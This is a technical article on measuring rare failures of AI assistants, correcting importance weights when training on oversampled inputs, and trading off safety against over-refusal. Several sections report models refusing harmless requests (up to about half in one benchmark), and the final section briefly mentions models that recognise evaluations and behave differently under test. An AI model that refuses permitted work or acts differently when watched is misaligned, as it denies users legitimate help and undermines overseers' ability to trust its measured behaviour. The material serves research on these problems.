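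d ln p_α(y)/dα = Σ_t [d(y_t) − average of d over possible tokens at position t],

where the average uses the amplified model's probabilities. The tester can calculate every term from the token probabilities of M and N. If P* is the failure rate in the sample and s the average slope, the estimate at any other point β is

P(β) = P* × exp(−s(α* − β)).

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. If the slope were 2, the estimates would be about 1.5 in 100,000 for M and 2 in a million for N. A slope 10% too low would make the estimate 2.5 times too high for M and 3 times too high for N. If the true slope changes by 0.1 for each unit of α, this curvature makes the estimate for N wrong by a factor of about 4.5. A larger sample reduces the error in the slope but not the error from curvature.

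Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, each of which they had also measured directly with at least five failures. The estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate in 37 cases. If they had instead labelled 1,024 ordinary outputs for each rate, most of the samples would have contained no failures. With the same number of labels, a line through four points was typically off by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for the single-point slope.

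For the 29 rates measured on short pieces of code, reweighting from a proposal tuned on labelled outputs was slightly more accurate than ALE. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but it used 56,100 labels and ALE used 14,300. ALE still needed 50,200 outputs in total, including unlabelled ones, so it mainly reduces the amount of labelling.

Extrapolation is sensitive to the choice of α*. When the researchers raised α* by 1, only 6 of 35 extrapolated estimates stayed within a factor of three. Reweighting was less sensitive, and all 35 of its estimates were within a factor of three even after an increase of 2. After an increase of 3, one reweighted estimate was 283 times too low because the sample was missing one output that had accounted for 99% of the previous estimate.

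### When the amplified model writes different failures

The other 12 rates came from longer functions, where code can fail in several ways. For each rate, Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage, which here means the share of failures in a large direct sample whose code also appeared among the amplified model's failures. The table shows seven of the 12 rates, with each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so a value of 1 means the two match.

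| Coverage | Measured rate (per 100,000) | Extrapolation | Reweighting, same outputs | Reweighting, tuned proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 61% | 110 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 94% | 9 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 720 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

In the first row, the amplified model wrote none of the failures in the direct sample, and the reweighted estimate was about 1% of the true rate. A tuned proposal hardly helped. In the second row, one heavily weighted output made the reweighted estimate 11 times too high. With coverage of 90% or more, reweighted estimates were always within a factor of about 1.6 of the true rate, while extrapolation overestimated one rate fivefold.

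Extrapolation does not require sampling the target's own failures, but its slope comes entirely from failures that the amplified model writes. Failures it does not write may become rarer at a different pace. The two paces happened to be close enough in the first two rows, but in the third the estimate was an eighth of the true rate. These low-coverage results come from only 21, 5 and 8 directly observed failures. In the second and third rows, the failing code used a safe function but did not catch an error, so it failed the security test without showing the vulnerability that the test was meant to detect.

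A tester cannot calculate coverage without the large direct sample that the method is meant to avoid. Both estimates come from the same outputs, so comparing them requires no more sampling, and ALE reports the reweighted one as a cross-check. In the first row they differ by a factor of 100, which is a clear warning. In the third row they differ by only a factor of three, although both are far too low.

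## Training on oversampled inputs while keeping the objective

Deletion requests make up only one request in 10,000, so a developer who wants the assistant to handle them better can oversample them in training, as the tester did to measure the failure rate. The weights p/q keep the training objective matched to deployment, but only if the developer applies them at the right point in the calculation.

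### The weighted gradient

Supervised training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its average loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. Write ℓ(x; θ) for the loss on case x. The loss in deployment is

L(θ) = Σ p(x) ℓ(x; θ) = Σ q(x) w(x) ℓ(x; θ).

The weight w(x) does not depend on θ, so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = Σ p(x) ∇ℓ(x; θ) = Σ q(x) w(x) ∇ℓ(x; θ).

A developer who draws cases from q and multiplies each case's gradient by that case's weight gets, on average, the same gradient as from deployment cases. This holds at every θ, so it stays true as the model changes.

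In reinforcement learning the model also writes the outputs, so θ affects which cases occur. Let π_θ(y|c) be the chance that the model answers prompt c with y, and R(c, y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(θ) = Σ_c p(c) Σ_y π_θ(y|c) R(c, y).

Since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇ln π_θ, the policy gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ_c q(c) w(c) Σ_y π_θ(y|c) R(c, y) ∇ln π_θ(y|c), with w(c) = p(c)/q(c).

The developer draws prompts from q, lets the current model answer them, and multiplies each answer's contribution by w(c). If another model, such as a steered copy, wrote the answers, the developer must also multiply by π_θ(y|c)/q(y|c), which changes with every update.

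### What oversampling can add

Oversampling makes the gradient less noisy. With g(x) for the gradient on case x and ‖g(x)‖ for its size, the variance over N draws is

(1/N) × [Σ p(x)²‖g(x)‖²/q(x) − ‖∇L‖²].

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q is proportional to p(x)‖g(x)‖. Suppose 1% of cases have gradients of size 1,000 and the rest have gradients of size 1. The first term is about 10,000 under naive sampling. The best proposal draws the large cases 91% of the time, which lowers the term to 121. An even split between the two groups gives 202, so a rough choice of q achieves most of the reduction.

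Oversampling cannot add information about situations that nobody has recorded or generated. If an assistant mishandles 20% of all deletion requests, the share it mishandles in a log of 20 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Drawing each of those 20 requests 250 times does not reduce that error. A large model may also memorise the 20 right answers. Drawing a prompt more often does produce new answers, but if the model fails on that prompt once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 64 answers will contain no failures 99.4% of the time, and the developer then learns nothing about how the model fails.

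### Classifiers trained on balanced data

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, although only 0.1% of requests in deployment are harmful. An ambiguous request arrives whose wording is five times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is harmful are

(share harmful/share harmless) × 5.

In the training data the shares are equal, so the odds are 5 to 1 and the classifier gives a probability of 83%. In deployment the odds are (0.001/0.999) × 5, or about 1 to 200, and the right probability is 0.5%.

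King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give a simple correction. They studied wars between pairs of countries, where a data set of 303,814 yearly observations contained only 1,042 at war. Collecting every war and a small random sample of peaceful pairs can save up to 99% of the variable cost of gathering data. A logistic regression on that sample estimates the effects of the explanatory variables correctly, and only its constant term is wrong. If τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ the share in the sample, the correction is to subtract

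ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

from the log-odds. In the example this is ln 999, or 6.9. The classifier's log-odds of 1.6 become −5.3, which is 0.5% again.

The same idea works for a classifier with several classes. If class k has share p_k in deployment and q_k in training, the developer can subtract ln(q_k/p_k) from that class's logit after training. The developer can instead add that amount during training and leave it out afterwards, so that the network's logits fit the deployment shares.

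The other method weights the loss by τ/ȳ for events and (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) for the rest. Here the weights are 0.002 for harmful requests and 1.998 for harmless ones. Correcting the log-odds is somewhat more efficient if the model has the right form, but weighting is more robust if it doesn't. King and Zeng prefer weighting in most cases where τ is known, once the standard errors and small-sample bias have been corrected.

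Neither method corrects for drawing harmful and harmless examples from different sources. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans, because the two groups also differ in how inclined they are to seek care. Similarly, a classifier trained on harmful requests from red-teamers and harmless requests from logs could learn to recognise red-teamers.

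The log-odds correction also applies only when the developer selects cases by their label. Suppose the developer oversamples all deletion requests, harmful or not. This does not change the probability that a given request is harmful, so subtracting 6.9 would introduce an error. Weights still matter if the model cannot fit every request well, because they determine which requests it fits at the expense of others.

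### Where the weight goes in GRPO

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others:

A_i = (r_i − m)/s,

where r_i is the answer's reward and m and s are the group's mean and standard deviation. Multiplying every reward for a prompt by w has no effect, because

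(w·r_i − w·m)/(w·s) = (r_i − m)/s.

A developer who applied Christiano's scaling to the rewards would therefore oversample the high-stakes prompts without correcting for it.

Some implementations add a small constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025). The cancellation is then incomplete, but the result is still far from correct. With a weight of 1/5,000, one failure among 64 answers and a constant of 0.0001, the advantages shrink to about a fifth of their original size instead of 1/5,000 of it.

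The weight has to multiply the prompt's whole contribution after normalisation. In GRPO's definition, that gives

w(c) × (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min[ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_i] − β·KL }.

Here G is the number of answers and |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio ρ is the current model's probability for a token divided by the probability assigned by the model that wrote the answer, and the clip keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The last term penalises drift from a reference model.

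Multiplying only the normalised advantage by w(c) gives the right reward term but leaves the penalty unweighted. If half of the training prompts are deletion requests with a weight of 1/5,000, the penalty on those prompts is 5,000 times too strong relative to their rewards.

Putting the weight inside ρ is worse because clipping then stops the model from learning from some of its answers. If ε is 0.2, the clip range is 0.8 to 1.2, but on deletion requests the weight lowers ρ to about 0.0002. When one of these answers has a negative advantage, the minimum is the clipped value, which doesn't depend on θ. The gradient is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from its bad answers to deletion requests. On ordinary prompts, where the weight is about 2, it learns nothing from its good answers.

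Correct weights restore GRPO's own objective, which differs from average reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with very large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √σ, where σ is the success rate on a prompt. This objective multiplies a small improvement in σ by 1/√(σ(1 − σ)), which is 2 for a prompt the model gets right half the time and 100 for one it fails once in 10,000 tries. With 64 answers per group, the factor for the second prompt is only about 8 (more exactly √63), because nearly all groups contain no failure and produce no update.

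*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this uneven weighting a difficulty bias. The Dr. GRPO variant removes it by dropping the division by s. An overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the variant's formula as A_i = r_i − m. With this formula, a weight on the reward does carry through to the update. Dropping the division may also reduce noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the normalised gradient, which rises as the variance of the rewards falls. Other things equal, the bound is 2,500 times as high at a failure rate of one in 10,000 as at one in two.

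### Gradient clipping and adaptive optimisers

Developers often also clip the gradient itself, shrinking any update above a set size. This affects rare, high-stakes cases most. In the example with Christiano's prices, one decision in 100,000 was worth $10,000 and the others one cent. If each decision produces its own update in proportion to its reward, and the developer clips updates at ten times the common size, then without oversampling a $10,000 decision counts as only ten cents. The large decisions' share of the total falls from 91% to 0.01%. If the developer instead samples both kinds of decision equally often and weights them to correct for this, the rewards become 20 cents and 2 cents, and the larger update just fits under the limit. Clipping is therefore another reason to oversample, provided that the developer applies the weights before clipping.

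Adam, a common optimiser, divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients, so multiplying all the gradients by a constant has almost no effect on the update. If a developer trains for a long stretch on deletion requests alone, Adam will gradually cancel their weight of 1/5,000. Mixing deletion requests with other requests in every batch preserves the ratio between their weights.

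Software can also cancel the weights by dividing a batch's loss by the sum of its weights. If a batch contains only one case, that case then has an effective weight of 1, whatever weight the developer assigned. Dividing by the number of cases avoids this.

### Rare events in simulators

Reinforcement learning researchers worked on rare events long before language models. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) compared a gradient-based method with an evolutionary one for training agents to choose partners. As the important events became rarer, the gradient-based method did much worse, while the evolutionary method was unaffected.

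Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, considered events that happen regardless of what an agent does, such as a network link breaking. They assumed a simulator in which they could raise the event's known probability from ε to ε̂. A step with the event gets the weight ε/ε̂, and any other step gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). Their algorithm estimates the event's share of the long-run reward and moves ε̂ towards it, while keeping ε̂ away from 0 and 1.

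They tried it on a simulated telecommunications network joining ten cities. Each link failed about once in four years, and undelivered traffic incurred large penalties. The algorithm settled on a higher rate of about one failure per link every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while the standard method took much longer runs to reach the same value. But Frank and colleagues only evaluated a fixed policy, or rule for choosing actions, and did not use the estimates to improve it.

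Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, alternated between improving the policy with a weighted gradient and adjusting the proposal to make that gradient less noisy. They tested this on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large.

The method learned to sample the rare episodes about 80% of the time when the policy had separate features for them, and about 90% when the features were shared. The variance formula above gives 91% if gradients are proportional to penalties. Ordinary training improved on normal episodes but made almost no progress overall. The new method learned normal episodes more slowly than ordinary training when features were separate, but soon caught up when they were shared, because what it learned in the rare episodes also helped in the normal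 ones.

Rare episodes can produce gradients on a very different scale, so Ciosek and Whiteson used a form of Newton's method, which sets a learning rate for each parameter. They noted that Adam could also do this, but that it would complicate the search for a proposal because reducing noise in the gradient would no longer reduce noise in the update by the same amount.

Both methods require a simulator and the event's true probability. That is realistic for link failures or wind, and might be for tool crashes when training an AI agent. But the probability of an agent's own mistakes is unknown and changes with training.

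Prioritised experience replay, a technique for training agents on stored experience, applies the correction gradually. It draws experiences more often if the agent's earlier predictions about them were poor. If experience i has probability P(i) and the store holds N of them, its weight is

w_i = (1/(N·P(i)))^β,

with β rising to 1 by the end of training. An experience drawn 100 times as often as average has a weight of 1/10 when β is 0.5, so it counts ten times too much, and a weight of 1/100 when β is 1. The reasoning is that a biased update does little harm early on, when the target is still moving, and more harm near the end. Even at β = 1, the weights only restore the proportions of the store. If its contents differ from deployment, or lack a kind of accident altogether, the training inherits the gap.

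### Choosing prompts for language models

Most recent work on prompt sampling tries to save compute on mathematics problems, where rare failures are not the concern. When a group of answers to the same prompt is all right or all wrong, every answer has zero advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), this can happen for more than half of prompts, even with 32 answers each. *MaPP* (2026) divides the remedies into those that generate answers for extra prompts and discard the uninformative groups, and those that predict each prompt's difficulty beforehand. Discarding groups wastes the compute used to generate them (*Beyond Normalization*, 2026).

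Discarding uninformative groups need not change the objective much, because they would have added nothing to the reward gradient. Replacing them with informative groups from the same distribution makes the average update larger without changing its direction. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantages within the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. Without that division, the bias disappears once the average includes the discarded groups.

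Predicting difficulty is riskier for rare failures because these methods favour prompts that the model gets right about half the time. If the chance of selection is proportional to the variance of the reward, a prompt that the model fails once in 10,000 tries is 2,500 times less likely to be drawn than one it fails half the time. Weights could correct the average, but they would make the few sampled failures extremely influential.

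One method gets its weights from GRPO itself. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, draw each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation s_c of its rewards. GRPO then divides the prompt's gradient by s_c, so the two factors cancel:

Σ_c (s_c/S) × (∇J_c/s_c) = (1/S) Σ_c ∇J_c, where S is the sum of all the s_c.

The result points in the same direction as the gradient of average reward over the training prompts, so adding another weight of 1/s_c would apply the correction twice. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the method slightly outperformed the alternatives, though Ge and colleagues measured this on the training problems themselves. They estimate s_c from groups of eight answers. A prompt that the model fails once in 10,000 tries would look fully solved in 99.9% of such groups, and a rule that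 stops drawing solved prompts could drop it, which would violate the support condition.

In *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) sample from answers the model has already written. They draw each answer with probability proportional to |A_i|/√c_i, where c_i is the combined length of the prompt and answer, and multiply its loss by the inverse of that probability, after normalisation. An 8-billion-parameter model matched ordinary GRPO's best score on competition mathematics with 51% fewer tokens in the update stage. Its best average accuracy on four benchmarks was 78.8%, against 78.5% for ordinary GRPO. The saving does not count the compute used to generate the answers, which would be most of the total if failures were rare.

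The sampling rule and the importance weights can contribute separately. *Informed Masking* (2026) tested this on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It skewed the choice of which words to mask during training, then compared results with and without importance weights, which preserve the original objective. Accuracy was nearly the same, so the improvement came from seeing more useful examples and did not depend on changing the objective.

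### Changing the objective on purpose

Training on oversampled cases without weights changes the objective, perhaps to one that nobody chose. If half of the training requests are deletions, an error on a deletion counts 10,000 times as much as the same error on another request. If a tenth are deletions, it counts about 1,100 times as much. A lost file may well deserve a higher penalty than a clumsy sentence, but the size of the penalty should not depend on the share of deletions in the batch.

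The case for full correction is strongest when the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. Over a billion uses, a developer who minimises average harm also minimises the expected total, and training still rewards the assistant for doing its everyday work well. Ciosek and Whiteson also optimise for the average, and contrast this with methods that deliberately avoid risk.

If some errors are worse than others, the developer can give each kind an explicit penalty and keep the weights at p/q. For a classifier, the penalties can be applied after training, by changing the threshold for blocking. Suppose that missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The developer should then block any request whose probability of harm is above about 0.1%, which includes the ambiguous request at 0.5%. If missing a harmful request is only 100 times as bad, the threshold is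 about 1% and the ambiguous request should go through. With the uncorrected estimate of 83%, it would be blocked in both cases. The drawback of explicit penalties is that somebody has to decide how large the penalty for a catastrophe should be, and training with a very large one can make an assistant refuse almost everything.

*Reinforce-Ada* deliberately changes the objective in a different way, by replacing each prompt's success rate σ with a function f(σ). This multiplies each prompt's gradient by f′(σ). The developer can apply this factor as a weight or by drawing more answers, but doing both would apply it twice.

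Worst-group training minimises the highest average loss among several groups of inputs, such as deletions, payments and ordinary questions. It suits a developer who does not know how common each group will be, because the average loss under any mix of the groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. But some groups are hard for any model. If the best possible error rate on ambiguous requests is 10%, the objective does not reward reducing errors on the other groups below 10%.

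Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst share α of outcomes. Minimising it makes sense when many good outcomes cannot make up for one terrible outcome. When failures are rare, however, the usual choices of α may give the same result as minimising average harm. The earlier assistant pays a wrong $1 refund once in 10,000 uses and causes $1 million of damage by wiping a database once in 10 million, so its average harm is about 10 cents per use. With α at 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes includes all the failures and many harmless uses. The CVaR is therefore 100 times the average, or about $10, and minimising one minimises the other. The two measures can rank systems differently only when α is close to the failure rate. With α at one in 10 million, the CVaR is $1 million and only the database wipes count. A developer would need to oversample them to see any, and would still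 need the weights to work out which outcomes belong to the worst ten-millionth of deployment.

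## What trained networks do with the weights

Importance weights of p/q make the average gradient correct at every training step, but users interact only with the final network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that a network trained for long enough can end up much the same whatever importance weights are used.

In the paper's main experiment, researchers trained small image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted the two classes in 17 ways, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained nine networks for each weighting. Early in training, a heavier weight on dogs made the networks label more test pictures as dogs. Over 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, this effect faded until most weightings gave the same results as no weighting. On average, 82% of the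 weightings agreed on a test picture's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote of its nine networks.

The effect of the weights fades slowly. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but under the more extreme weights its answers took over 100 epochs to settle. Stopping early therefore preserves some effect, but how much depends on when training stops.

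Regularisation, which restrains a network from fitting its data too closely, can also preserve part of the weights' effect. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, did this, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. In a deeper network, the effect was still present after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, but disappeared without it. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose an L2 penalty that gives the weights the right amount of influence.

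In the test most relevant to oversampling, they removed some pictures of one class and reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. The networks still assigned too many test pictures to the larger class. This suggests that the method of oversampling matters. Repeating logged deletion requests adds no new examples, so a network that fits all its data would behave about the same with or without the weights. Collecting 5,000 new deletion requests does add examples, and small weights may not cancel their influence.

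### Why the effect fades

Suppose a classifier sees one harmless request at x = −1 and one harmful request at x = 1, and refuses whenever θx + b is above zero. An example's margin m is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when the margin is large. If the harmful example has weight w, the total loss is about

w·e^(−(θ + b)) + e^(−(θ − b)).

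For a given θ, the best b is ½ ln w, which puts the boundary at

x = −ln w/(2θ).

With w = 256, the boundary is at −0.55 when θ is 5 and at −0.055 when θ is 50. Once both examples are on the correct side, a larger θ always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing θ. The boundary therefore approaches zero, midway between the two examples, for any w. Zero is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

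Giving an example a weight of w has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln w. For a weight of 256, that reduction is only 5.5, while the margins grow without limit. They grow slowly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so reaching θ = 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching θ = 5.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear classifier converges to the same maximum-margin direction under any bounded weights if some boundary separates the classes. Their bound on the remaining gap to that direction shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps. If some examples can't be separated, the weights affect the final solution because the classifier has to trade errors on those examples against each other.

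Weights also change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183, whereas with weights it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training reaches the same final solution with or without weights.

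### Changing the loss or the penalty

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of the loss. They replace it with a polynomial tail, such as 1/m. In the example, the loss becomes w/(θ + b) + 1/(θ − b), and the best boundary is at

x = −(√w − 1)/(√w + 1).

For w = 256 this is −0.88, however large θ becomes, so the weight keeps its effect.

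The researchers tested the new loss on two unbalanced sets of images, training until the networks classified every training image correctly. With weights, it beat the standard loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. But it did best when the usual weights, p/q, were raised to a power, 3/2 on one data set and 2 on the other, and their theory for a simplified case gives an exponent of 3. So the new loss lets the weights influence the result again, but p/q is not the right choice of weight. The loss would also be awkward for a language model, which needs accurate token probabilities as well as correct classifications. Early stopping helped with both losses, and discarding data from the larger groups was a strong alternative.

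Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to methods that keep adjusting the weights during training, including worst-group training. They proved that, with a squared-error loss, very wide networks trained this way end up computing almost the same function as with unweighted training. An L2 penalty changes this only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. They illustrated this with a linear model trained on six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. With a penalty of 0.1, weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, the parameters differed, but the training loss no longer fell to zero.

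These proofs assume very long training and networks that are linear or extremely wide. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can help on easy tasks, but cite earlier comparisons on real applications where it brought no significant improvement.

### Language models

The theory applies least well to pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. The same text can continue in many ways, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero and must trade some predictions off against others. In this respect, pretraining resembles the inseparable case, in which weights keep their influence.

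Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics, without changing the data, raised the score on school maths problems from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on a general knowledge test also rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%. When they added code to the mixture and set the weights automatically, the average gain over five benchmarks grew from 5.9 percentage points after 120 billion tokens to 7.8 after 240 billion. Most of these figures come from single runs.

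Weighting a kind of data more heavily affects training differently from sampling it more often. In Li, Xu and colleagues' *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024), the two methods gave the same average gradient for a translation model with one rare language, but its variance between batches was 0.62 with oversampling and 2.25 with weighting. Oversampling learned faster but was more likely to overfit the rare language. The paper's remedy was to oversample heavily at first and then return to natural proportions. Across eight languages, this schedule improved translation into the rarest by 3.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with natural proportions throughout, and lowered scores for the most common ones by 0.2. A developer could use the same schedule for rare requests, so that the final stage of training needs no weights, but the model might then forget some of what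 it learned from those requests.

Fine-tuning on a small safety set is closer to Byrd and Lipton's setting, because a large model can fit a few hundred examples almost perfectly. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) also cites earlier findings that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. Weights can still matter in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), a 2-billion-parameter model learned mathematics poorly when the weights applied to single tokens, and much better when they applied to whole sequences. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) found that weights computed from raw gradients made fine-tuning worse, while weights that took the optimiser into account improved it.

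The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) gave more weight to prompts the model usually got wrong. On number puzzles, a model that began at 2.5% accuracy reached about 80% with this weighting, compared with 74% under GRPO. Accuracy under the two methods was similar for the first 150 to 200 steps and diverged only afterwards, so the effect appeared late instead of fading. In two other experiments, on models already fine-tuned to reason, the weights made no meaningful difference.

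None of these experiments oversampled a rare kind of input and then weighted it by p/q. They show that weights can influence a language model, but not that weighting by p/q restores the behaviour that training on deployment data would have produced. A developer could test this by training a small model three times, once on natural data, once on oversampled data and once on oversampled data with weights. If the correction works, the first and third models should behave alike on ordinary requests.

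### Refusing harmless requests

The mix of answers in fine-tuning data can affect a model on tasks it wasn't trained on. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), raising the share of negative shopping reviews from about 20% to 50% made a model tend to call film reviews negative too. The log-odds correction could handle such a shift in a classifier with a fixed set of labels, but a chatbot can refuse in many ways, so it has no single logit to correct.

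A developer who oversamples dangerous requests usually oversamples refusals with them. The model may then over-refuse, meaning it refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Refusing more can look like an improvement in safety. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) replaced the answers to 2,000 harmless medical questions with refusals and mixed them with 5,000 normal examples. Training on this mixture, which contained no examples chosen for being harmful, raised the measured safety of models that handle images and text.

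Measurements of over-refusal vary widely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic tests are close to saturated on six recent models, so the tests no longer separate those models well. Yet in *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken requests, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background.

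These tests are themselves oversampled. OR-Bench-Hard-1K, for example, consists of prompts selected because language models tended to refuse them. If one in 200 real requests were like those in *AOR-Bench*, a 48.8% refusal rate on them would affect about 0.24% of traffic.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on changing the training mixture. It fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters on attack prompts alone, and then on the same prompts mixed with an equal number of harmless ones written to look like attacks. The ranges in the table cover two ways of choosing the attack prompts and, in the first row, two test sets.

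| Result | 8B, attacks only | 8B, mixed | 3B, attacks only | 3B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless requests that look like attacks | 74–84% | 30–51% | 90–94% | 52–72% |
| Refused plain harmless requests | 32–36% | 14–17% | 44–55% | 14–19% |
| Successful attacks (WildJailbreak test) | 2.1–3.1% | 5.1–7.9% | 0.9–1.1% | 3.4–6.8% |

Whether the mixture is better depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack and the rest resemble the plain harmless requests. For the 8B model trained on the hardest attack prompts, mixing then adds about 3 successful attacks per 100,000 requests and prevents roughly 18,000 needless refusals. Mixing is worth doing unless a successful attack is at least about 6,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, which might well be true if the attack obtains instructions that could help to kill many people.

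Adding safety data does not always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning two models on mathematics. A few safety examples from one source made attacks much less successful, but adding more sometimes made attacks more successful again. When the examples came from another source, safety got worse as their share increased. Safer models also generally refused more harmless requests.

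The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the model learning to associate refusal with harmless phrases that appear in harmful training requests. Training on 248 harmless examples built around such phrases gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than training on about 22,000 general ones.

The two-example classifier shows why near-matches are effective. Its boundary lies midway between the harmless example at −1 and the harmful one at 1, so it refuses a harmless request at 0.5. Adding a thousand harmless examples at −1, or increasing the weight on the existing one, will not move the final boundary. Adding a single harmless example at 0.5 moves it to 0.75. The developer therefore needs harmless examples close to the harmful ones, even if the weights are correct.

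Changing the training answers can also reduce over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on explanations of why a request was harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, across safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. *FalseReject* (2025) provides training examples aimed at over-refusal and mixes 1,300 of them with 12,000 general ones. In reinforcement learning, the developer can reward helpfulness directly. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages an answer-quality score with a score from a language model that checks whether the answer is a refusal.

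### Careful only on familiar inputs

A model can also learn to behave carefully only on inputs that look like the oversampled ones. *DataRx* suggests this may be one reason extra safety data sometimes backfired. The selected examples covered few kinds of risk, and the model may have overfitted to those. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examines a related failure, in which a model's refusals in conversation do not carry over to its actions as an agent.

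Suppose an assistant mishandles 1% of deletion requests, and a developer trains it on thousands of generated requests that all name a specific file. Afterwards it mishandles only 0.01% of requests that name a file, but still 1% of vaguer ones, such as a request to clear out old material. If 30% of real deletion requests name a file, the failure rate on real requests falls only from 1% to about 0.7%, while a test with new requests from the same generator would show a hundredfold improvement.

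Weights cannot correct this, because the training data contains no vague requests to weight. The developer can detect the problem by setting aside part of the log before any oversampling and keeping it out of training. Ten million logged requests contain about 1,000 deletions, in their natural variety. If the hundredfold improvement were real, the assistant would probably mishandle none of them. At a failure rate of 0.7%, it will mishandle about seven, which is enough to expose the problem. Searching for file names to find these deletions would leave out the vague requests again.

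Over-refusal takes less work to find in the same held-out log, because needless refusals are usually much more common than dangerous failures. If the refusal rate on 10,000 random harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 1%, there would be about 100 refusals instead of 20.

To find out what the careful behaviour depends on, the developer can train a classifier to tell the generated requests from logged ones, then use it to score the held-out deletion requests. If nearly all the failures are on requests that the classifier scores as unlike the generated ones, the assistant is probably responding to features of the generated requests. Models that recognise evaluations can also respond to the layout of a test, so the held-out requests should keep their original format, including the earlier conversation and the state of the files.

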